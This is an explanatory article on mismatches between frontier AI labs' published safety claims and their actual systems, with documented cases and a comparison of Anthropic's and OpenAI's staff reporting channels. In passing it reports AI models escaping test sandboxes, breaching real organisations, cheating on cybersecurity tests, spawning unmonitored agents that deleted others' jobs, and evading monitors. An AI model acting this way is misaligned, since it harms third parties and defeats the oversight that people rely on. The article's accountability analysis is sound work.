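# Reporting Discrepancies Between an AI Lab's Published Safety Status and the Systems It Runs

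## What AI labs publish about safety, and what counts as a discrepancy

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish documents about how dangerous those models are, which safeguards protect them and which tests they went through before release. Most of the underlying facts, such as which version of a model is answering users, which filters are on and who can copy the model's files, are visible only inside the company. Sometimes the documents don't match the systems the company runs, and reporting such a discrepancy means telling somebody who can act on it. The person reporting it may be an employee, a contractor, a customer or an independent researcher.

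Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. A California law, Senate Bill 53, also requires large developers to publish such a policy and comply with it.

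### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

The most general of these documents is the safety framework, which sets out the safeguards a developer requires for particular model capabilities. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is released with a particular model and describes its safety tests and safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic added the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers several models, including some that only Anthropic's staff use. A model's published safety status is what its developer says in any of these documents is currently true of the model.

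Anthropic's newest example is from November 2026, when it released one model under two names, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is for general use, with filters that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. When a filter blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and goes mainly to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also judges that the model has not crossed CB-2, the second of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the model has not crossed CB-2.

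In the same system card, Anthropic states that it does not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met its threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". One day later, in a filing with the US securities regulator, it announced that it had met that threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two passages and concludes that both can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) supports this reading, because it counts the threshold as met if the company observes *or expects* a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Two statements can therefore look contradictory without involving a discrepancy, so anyone considering a report first needs to check which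 model, date and definition each statement refers to.

OpenAI uses two labels, High and Critical. In the wording METR reproduces, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Each label also implies a claim about safeguards. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. Under an earlier version of the scale, OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" because they could help experts plan the use of known biological threats.

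Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation measures. One level, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, covers a model that helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The company can maintain that a model is safe to use even after it reaches a Critical Capability Level, because the safety claim rests on the mitigations. Someone checking that claim therefore has to check both whether the model has reached the level and whether the mitigations work.

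### How Anthropic's levels changed in 2026

Many people still know Anthropic's framework by its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards tied to a model's capabilities. Until February 2026, reaching a capability threshold triggered a required standard. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, a model able to help people with an undergraduate science background make and deploy weapons of mass destruction needed the ASL-3 standards for both deployment and security. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

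Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that arrangement for future models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons: tests had left the company unsure whether models had passed a threshold or only come near it, governments had moved slowly, and the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls nonbinding and grades in public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists one of these goals, an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters, as completed in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target.

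Anthropic still uses the term ASL, but more narrowly. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the term describes the safeguards on existing models, and Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections against the non-novel weapons threat. For future capabilities, Anthropic no longer lists controls and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

This affects what a reporter can allege. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required at least the ASL-4 security standard, meant to stop state-level thieves, for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, so running such a model with weaker security would have broken the policy. Version 3.4 lists comparable security (roughly level 4 on a scale by the research institute RAND) among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold consists of ambitious security research,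 comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attacks on its own safeguards, and published reports on all of these. Lacking level-4 security would therefore no longer count as noncompliance, which means that a developer has failed to do what its own framework requires.

Under version 3.4, when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic will either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. Anthropic may therefore depart from the description if it discloses the deviation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still rests largely on self-reporting. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep in practice. That seems right to a point, since readers can compare an honest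 description with the facts, but only if they have some way to learn the facts.

### Six kinds of discrepancy

A discrepancy is a difference between a lab's published safety status and the model, safeguards or procedures it actually uses. Discrepancies overlap with noncompliance, but a false sentence in a system card is a discrepancy even if no rule in the lab's framework covers the subject. Six kinds are worth separating because they differ in who can notice them and what evidence proves them.

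1. The developer runs a different model version from the one tested. Variants of a model are common. According to thezvi, METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that version was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing the stronger variant errs on the side of caution, and here the difference was public. The worrying case is the reverse, where the tested version was weaker or better behaved than the one in service and nobody mentions it.

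2. The developer states safeguards that are not active. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, so if the filters failed on some route into Fable, the people using that route would in effect have Mythos. The model would be exactly the one in the system card and the status would still be false.

3. The developer states a level of security that it has not achieved. Security claims are relative to an attacker. Anthropic defined its ASL-3 security standard against non-state attackers trying to steal a model, and since May 2025 has excluded sophisticated insiders from it. Evidence that an ordinary criminal group could walk off with the model would contradict the claim. Evidence that a skilled employee could do so would not, alarming as it might be.

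4. The statement omits an internal deployment, that is, use of a model inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on unreleased models, and SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) relates that it disclosed two, one of them in heavy internal use. Anthropic does not promise to list every such model. Version 3.4 covers those that it has determined could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports, and at a minimum any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis between reports runs from the company's own determination, so a slow determination can keep a model out of print without breaking the rule.

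5. The developer does not carry out a procedure that it promised. In a review of its first year under the RSP, Anthropic (2026) lists evaluations that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second lapse is the more serious, since a test that gets less out of a model than a determined user could may understate the danger. Anthropic judged that both posed minimal risk.

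6. New capabilities overtake a stated risk level. Here the statement was true when the developer published it. Better tools or further training can raise what a model can do, and version 2.2 accordingly treated six months' worth of such improvements as a reason for fresh tests. Under version 3.4 a Risk Report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later, so a reader could be relying on a description some seven months old. Anthropic does promise earlier updates for markedly riskier models. How fast a status can move is plain from its stock-market filings: on 2 November 2026 it warned that it might be nearing the automated-research threshold, and on 10 November it considered the threshold met, as Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* recounts.

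### What is not a discrepancy

A developer that openly changes its framework has not created a discrepancy, even when the change is for the worse. After those evaluations ran three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The delay was a lapse, but the longer interval was a policy decision, and people can criticise it as one. Outsiders can clearly distinguish the two only if the developer publishes what it changed, as Anthropic does with a changelog and marked-up versions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found commitments across the industry that had weakened without clear justification, and notes that without change logs outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer is adapting its commitments or retreating from them.

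An unsafe model is also not a discrepancy if the developer describes it accurately. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, and that the earlier Mythos 5 did so in 39%. Someone may reasonably think that a company should not deploy a model with a 39% rate, but that is an objection to the deployment decision and belongs in a separate complaint from one about a false figure.

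Discrepancies are hardest to identify when a company's commitments are too vague to break. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%, so companies could close at least part of the gap with known methods. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and they often left unclear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that, as a result, outsiders find it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments.

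These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and the scoring involves judgement. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, but vagueness remains a problem. On Mythos 5.2, thezvi asks what test result *would* have triggered the next biology threshold. He also rejects Anthropic's judgement on automated research, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company about 1.9-fold and possibly threefold. That estimate concerned a newer internal model, and Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of overall progress against a baseline that the company itself has to estimate. Anthropic concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". An employee who reported this disagreement would be reporting an opinion about a threshold, which is far harder to investigate than a report that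 a specific filter was off on a specific date. Employees can make the second kind of report even when the framework is vague, provided that the developer has stated somewhere that the filter is on.

### Four steps from observation to correction

A discrepancy remains unless someone notices and reports it, a competent person then investigates, and the developer corrects the system or the statement.

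To notice a discrepancy, a person has to know both what the lab has published and what it is running. An engineer may know that a filter is down but not have read the system card, and an outside researcher may know the card well but have no access to the servers. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which helps people inside the company learn what it says about its systems. Anyone who reports a discrepancy must then use a reporting channel, a defined route to someone responsible for handling the report. At Anthropic, the default recipient is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the framework.

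Besides technical skill, a competent investigator needs access to logs and settings, the authority to make colleagues answer, and enough independence from the original claim to conclude that it is wrong. An investigator may lack that independence. Under version 3.4, the RSO and the chief executive give final approval to each Risk Report, so a complaint that the report is inaccurate could go to one of the two people who approved it. This is one reason to offer staff other recipients.

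A developer can correct a published statement quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists corrections dated two days after release, including one to a wrong setting in a benchmark result. But a developer whose filter is off can end the discrepancy either by switching the filter on or by publishing that it is off, and only switching it on reduces the danger. Anthropic's rule on deviations allows both. Under the rule, the company also "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken this commitment.

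## Documented discrepancies and who found them

Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons should have run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, but did not. Anthropic published the details itself in August 2026. Discrepancies at other companies came out in less orderly ways, for instance when a reader compared two sets of benchmark scores or a survey happened to ask about the relevant issue.

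### Eleven months without the filters

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, it said they were meant to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model and to put significant obstacles on the most likely paths to a weapon. Its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, was meant to cover safeguards as well as models and rated the risk as very low. Anthropic now concedes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

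The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, many without any screening that would have stopped someone seeking a known weapon. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic, so nobody could find a dangerous exchange later without going back to the raw transcripts.

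Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to attack the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The point about length is reasonable under Anthropic's threat model, in which an attacker needs dozens of queries over weeks or months. But the overall conclusion depends on one model's screening of 133 million exchanges, and staff read fewer than a hundred of the transcripts.

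Anthropic also retroactively changed its February rating from very low to low, four months after the gap ended and six months after the original rating. Neither The Next Web nor Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports who first noticed that the filters were off. Anthropic concluded from the episode that other gaps of the same kind, still unknown to it, were more likely.

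### Faults that Anthropic found by looking, or by luck

Anthropic found and disclosed the late and weakly run evaluations from the first year of its RSP by reviewing its own compliance. It had promised evaluations every three months and had said it was important to run them with close to its best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. No outsider could have known about the three-day delay or the weaker tests.

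In July 2026 Anthropic again reviewed its own records and found a much more serious problem. Some cybersecurity evaluations that should have run in a sealed environment had given its models access to the open internet, and models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the misconfigured evaluations back to April, so the fault went unnoticed for about three months. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered it only in a large retrospective review triggered by events at OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff also took weeks to realise that their systems were trying to cheat on cybersecurity tests.

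Mowshowitz cites the episode to dispute the argument in Anthropic's August Risk Report that automated monitoring of logged transcripts would probably reveal a model behaving very badly. His objection is strong, because Anthropic had enough of a record to reconstruct what had happened but for three months had no particular reason to look.

The August report has a section on what Anthropic calls safety process failures. These help show how a company learns that its safeguards don't work as it believes, though not all of them contradict a published statement. In one, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, which nobody monitored either. Anthropic noticed when the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

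Anthropic had tried to keep a set of transcripts about models faking good behaviour out of its training data, because a model might learn the behaviour from them. Misconfigured filters let the transcripts through for several generations of models. Staff found this while investigating odd behaviour in a recent model. Anthropic had also believed that it had stopped nearly all the leaks that exposed a model's written reasoning to the system that grades it during training. Such leaks can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, so monitors can rely on it less. Anthropic kept finding more leaks, and estimated that they affected 5.1% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% of those for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In Mowshowitz's account, none of these discoveries began with a colleague's complaint.

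After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic found that a small number of people working for its data-labelling vendors had taken advantage of a flaw to get hold of an API key, a credential that gives a program access to a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the biological filters. The access route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The Next Web does not report how the tip reached Anthropic, but this is the only case here that might have come through a formal channel.

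Before publishing the August report, Anthropic also gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway, with the review attached. Readers can see both the report and the criticisms, but not the internal record behind them.

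### What readers and users could see for themselves

OpenAI released its o1 model on 5 December 2024 and published the system card the same day. The *o1 System Card* states that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models" and that exact figures for the model in production might vary slightly. In the published results, o1 often scored worse than its preview version. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, pointed this out on release day and wondered what OpenAI had done to make the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the benchmarks "were not run on the release version of o1" and that he was not entirely sure why the company hadn't communicated this better.

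Mowshowitz records the exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a long criticism of the card. He had sent OpenAI a request himself and had received no substantive answer by 13 December. *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, credits him more than anyone else with spotting the mismatch. Finding it required no inside knowledge because OpenAI had published both models' scores.

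Roon's defence was that the released version should be better than the one in the card. If so, OpenAI had measured dangerous capabilities on a weaker model than the one it sold, and its tests could understate what the released model can do. It is hard to say how much weaker the tested model was. In the web version of the card, OpenAI lists two checkpoints (saved states of a model in training), one near-final and one from release day, and describes the improvements between them as including better formatting and instruction following. Those don't sound like large gains in biology, for example, but a model that follows instructions better can also do better on a long test of autonomous work. METR, which tested o1 for OpenAI, also used an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI disclosed in the card.

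OpenAI was more exact the next time. The *o3-mini System Card* names the near-final and launched checkpoints and specifies that red teaming and two persuasion results came from the near-final one and all other results from the launched one. It also states that OpenAI had judged the earlier results still valid for the final model. The LessWrong essay expresses doubt that shaming companies over their tests works well. Shaming may have improved at least the labelling here, although a single later card can't show why OpenAI changed its practice.

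In 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found two discrepancies through the chatbot's answers. Both involved the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. In February, some users saw that Grok 3's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, although Musk had promoted the model as "maximally truth-seeking". Igor Babuschkin, then one of xAI's leading engineers, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out.

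At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, and users noticed within hours. The next day xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

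The Grok episodes fit the definition of a discrepancy less well than the other cases, because each time somebody broke an internal rule, and xAI's public statements about Grok were closer to advertising than to a safety status. But the episodes do show how much detection depends on the fault being conspicuous. It was obvious that something was wrong when Grok talked about South Africa under a post about baseball, but detecting a subtler change might have required a statistical test of the model's answers.

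### A survey that asked directly

Google DeepMind disclosed its discrepancy in response to a 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute asked companies whether the released version of their latest flagship model was the same one they had used for the final round of safety evaluations. Companies could answer yes, that they had modified the model further and described all the changes in the documentation, or that they had modified it without explicitly describing the changes.

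Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered yes. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had modified the model and described every change, but it added in a comment that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" between the tested and released versions, and that the model card summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. OpenAI's answer is unknown because the institute's table, apparently by mistake, repeats Google DeepMind's reply in OpenAI's column, including the comment about Gemini.

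The accurate choice for Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to be the last one, a modification without an explicit description. Google DeepMind chose differently because it counts 3.0 Pro as its last new flagship under its framework, and its full report on that model describes such changes. The lapse is probably small, and the company deserves some credit for volunteering it. But a reader of the 3.1 Pro card had no way to learn of any change, let alone judge whether it was very minor.

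The three "yes" answers are the companies' own statements, which the institute's survey does not test. Some companies did not answer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that more than half of the companies in the index took part, and that Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, considers even this an achievement.

The survey also asked companies how far they had implemented their safety frameworks, which comes close to asking whether they have any discrepancies. Google DeepMind answered that everything in its framework was fully implemented and operational. OpenAI chose "implementation in progress", and Z.ai had not published a framework. Anthropic and Meta both answered that they had implemented most of theirs. The form asked companies in that position to list the missing elements and give a timeline, but neither printed answer lists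 any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta therefore acknowledge that they have not yet fully implemented their published frameworks, but the survey does not show which parts are missing.

### Allegations that outsiders could not settle

Outsiders have also alleged discrepancies that they could not prove. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* contrasts this jump with Google's promise, in its framework, to run new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. The scores are good evidence that Google should have run new evaluations, but only its staff or records could show whether it did.

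Other disputes are about what the company promised. When critics complained about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI replied that the relevant wording in its framework was ambiguous. Model Republic notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that outside experts argued in July 2026 that OpenAI's models might already have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The experts inferred the capability level from an incident, and only OpenAI had the test results.

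Models that labs use internally are harder still for outsiders to assess. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". They have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may well be right. But a missing safeguard is a discrepancy only if the lab has claimed to have it. Some labs have made claims specific enough to check. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that its monitoring system runs across all standard internal deployments of its coding agents. An employee who knew of even one standard deployment without the monitor could contradict that claim.

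### Only public cases can be counted

A list of discrepancies can include only those that became public, which depends heavily on companies' willingness to publish them. Half of the cases in the table below are Anthropic's, but this does not show that its safeguards fail more often than other companies' do. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, and Mowshowitz writes that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad but would not have expected the company to disclose them all. Anthropic did withhold some information, including one incident, redacted in full, that the Mythos 5 review had judged among the most informative about how well its models are aligned.

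Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got past monitors and guardrails, and that most of the results are not public. Many of the incidents came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and nobody outside the companies knows how many would contradict a published claim. Staff who do know have had reasons to keep quiet, including the exit agreements that OpenAI used until 2024.

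A technology executive at the IT firm Advania UK argues in TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that the labs chose when to release their accounts of models escaping from tests in summer 2026, and that once one escape was public, the others had an incentive to come forward before somebody caught them hiding a similar one. He also traces three of the four escapes to the same outside evaluator, Irregular, and the same kind of mistake in setting up the test. If he is right, several companies had the same fault for some time and learned of it because one of them had an incident too large to keep private.

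The public record is also skewed in the kinds of discrepancy it contains. Anyone can notice a strange benchmark score or chatbot answer, but nobody outside Anthropic and its vendors could have noticed that a filter was off on a contractor platform. The recorded durations probably understate how long discrepancies last in general, because faults that are still running have no end date and are therefore missing from the record.

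| Case | Published claim | What the company ran or did | Who noticed, and how | How long it lasted | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first year of the RSP | Evaluations every three months, with close to its best techniques | One round finished late; some tests lacked basic techniques | Anthropic, in its own review | Three days for the late round; unknown for the rest | Listed the lapses, judged the risk minimal, lengthened the interval |
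| OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | Results apply to the o1 family | Some results came from a near-final checkpoint | Readers, from published scores | Noticed on release day; no substantive reply to Mowshowitz eight days later | An employee confirmed it; the web card lists both checkpoints |
| Grok, February 2025 | "Maximally truth-seeking" | Prompt excluded sources critical of Musk and Trump | Users, from the chatbot's output | Unknown | Blamed an employee, reversed the change |
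| Grok, May 2025 | No specific claim; internal review rule | Prompt pushed a political topic | Users, from public replies | Hours | Called it unauthorised, promised to publish prompts |
| Anthropic's biological filters | ASL-3 safeguards in force; risk very low | Filters off on contractor platforms | Unknown | Eleven months | Reviewed transcripts, raised the February rating to low |
| Contractors' access to Mythos Preview | No general release | Contractors used it without biological filters | Someone outside, by a tip | About two weeks for this model | Contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it |
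| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | Sealed test environments | Models had open internet access | Anthropic, in a review after events at OpenAI | About three months | Disclosed it in July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model card summary mentioned no later changes | Minor fine-tuning after the tests | Google DeepMind, when a survey asked | From release until the survey answer | Called the changes very minor |

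None of these eight cases is known to have come through a formal reporting channel, though the tip about the contractors and whatever first alerted Anthropic to the missing filters may have done so. Channels may also work better than this count suggests, because a fault that an employee reports and the company quietly fixes usually leaves no public record.

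## How staff reporting channels work

OpenAI published its rules for how staff can report safety concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic published its own in December 2025. Both companies have since revised their rules, which set out who receives a report and what the company promises to do next.

To compare the channels, suppose an engineer finds that the filters against biological weapons are off on one of the company's platforms, although the company said in its latest safety document that they were on. Anthropic had a fault of this kind for eleven months. After mentioning the problem to colleagues and seeing nothing done, the engineer decides to file a report.

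### Filing the report at Anthropic

At Anthropic the engineer would use the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy. Anthropic gave staff a revised version in February 2026 and posted it online on 24 March, according to the update log on the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The governance section of version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) repeats the main promises and adds to them.

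The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies and reviews the companies' reporting rules. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic wrote the December version of the policy for employees and board members, though research partners and outside evaluators also seemed able to use it. AIWI could not tell how far it covered contractors. Anthropic has since told the Future of Life Institute that it protects contractors, suppliers and former employees who report. Contractor coverage matters in the example because most people on such a platform may be contractors, as they were in Anthropic's own case.

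The report has to allege noncompliance with the RSP. The engineer can probably do that, since Anthropic has promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections and to disclose noteworthy deviations from what it describes in a Risk Report. Leaving a filter off without recording it arguably breaks both promises. A wrong figure in a system card might break neither, in which case someone who wanted to report it would have to use a broader internal whistleblowing policy, which Anthropic says covers violations of law, company policies and its standards. Anthropic has not published that policy, so outsiders can't tell how Anthropic would handle the report.

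The engineer can send an email or use an anonymous hotline supplied by an outside firm, NAVEX, but must leave protected technical details out of either report. The engineer could presumably name the platform and the dates but might have to omit how the filter works. This precaution is sensible because a description of a weapons filter could help somebody get around it. But it leaves the recipient with little proof of the allegation, so the evidence has to come from the company's own logs.

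A case manager handles the report, which goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or another senior leader. Under version 3.4, staff must have a choice of recipients that includes at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, to take proportionate corrective action if the report proves correct, and to document the report and the findings. It also gives the board quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, including unsubstantiated ones. This is one of the better features of the system, since an executive who dismisses a report still has to account for it to the directors.

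If Anthropic concludes that the report is correct and involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board. It "may provide public notice" but doesn't have to. The engineer could therefore be right about the filters and get them switched back on without the public learning that the earlier statement was false. Anthropic has separately promised to disclose noteworthy deviations, so the matter might appear in a later Risk Report if the company judged it noteworthy.

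Anthropic does not define "promptly". The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's policy 0 out of 10 on acknowledging reports within seven days and 0 on giving feedback within three months. An anonymous reporter can exchange messages with investigators through the hotline, but has no date by which to expect a reply.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In the December 2025 version, the RSO decided whether to investigate a report at all. In the February version, Anthropic promises an investigation.

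According to version 3.4, the RSO also approves decisions to develop or deploy models and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Under the December rules, an RSO could have approved a deployment, received a complaint about it, decided that the RSP allowed it, and gone no further. The rules now require an investigation and a written record. The RSO can still interpret the rule at issue, so the change protects a reporter more against being ignored than against an unfavourable reading of the RSP.

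Anthropic has also widened the choice of recipients. A version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* from before the 2026 rewrite promised staff only a way to notify the RSO anonymously. AIWI records that by December 2025, reports about the conduct of the RSO, then Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, went to the company's president. Version 3.4 of the policy requires at least one recipient of such a report to be a board member.

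The new rule changes less than it seems to. Daniela Amodei, the president in December 2025, was a board member and is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic could satisfy the rule by sending the report to her, as before. Requiring that the report also go to a director from outside management would help the reporter more. The rule also covers only the RSO's conduct, although the chief executive shares final approval of every Risk Report. An employee who thinks the chief executive approved a misleading Risk Report can avoid the RSO by reporting to another executive, but that executive probably works for the chief executive too.

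The February version also introduced informal inquiries, which let employees ask about a possible violation without filing a report. These are useful to an engineer who isn't sure whether the platform has an exemption. Many apparent discrepancies probably have an innocent explanation, which the engineer can learn in a short conversation. But an informal inquiry does not put the matter on record or trigger an investigation. Anybody who wants Anthropic to investigate has to make clear that they are filing a report.

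An outside reviewer may later look at how Anthropic handled a staff report. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it kept the RSP's main procedural commitments. The promise to investigate is procedural, so the reviewer could reasonably ask whether each report led to an investigation and a written finding. But Anthropic excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review's focus, so a reviewer who found a complete file with a poor conclusion would have no clear mandate to object.

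### Filing the same report at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) covers every kind of complaint, from harassment and bribery to unsafe models. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI sorts reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns and treats the two very differently.

OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, which it lists first, and insufficient safeguards against known risks. The engineer's report about the filters fits both. OpenAI would prefer the engineer to raise the problem in the ordinary course of work with the people who build or launch the product. Staff who have tried that, or who feel uncomfortable doing so, can go to the Compliance team at any time, directly or through a hotline called the Integrity Line. The hotline lets Compliance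 and an anonymous reporter write to each other, and OpenAI states that it cannot use the metadata to identify the reporter.

Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject to determine whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, the decision with sufficient information. It may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that suitable people are already handling. Or it may pass the matter to senior leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee, or the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders on safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI states that the review "is not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over, but sets no deadline for finishing it, and warns that not every employee will be satisfied with the result.

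This procedure suits a disagreement about whether a safeguard is strong enough, because Compliance can ask how the decision was made. It suits the missing filters less well. If a wrong setting disabled them, there was no decision to review, and the engineer needs someone to find out how long the filters were off and who used the model during that time. Compliance may well do this. The experts it consults would presumably see the problem at once, and switching on a filter doesn't require a formal finding. But OpenAI has not promised to establish the facts, whereas Anthropic has promised to investigate and record what it finds.

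### When a breach counts as misconduct

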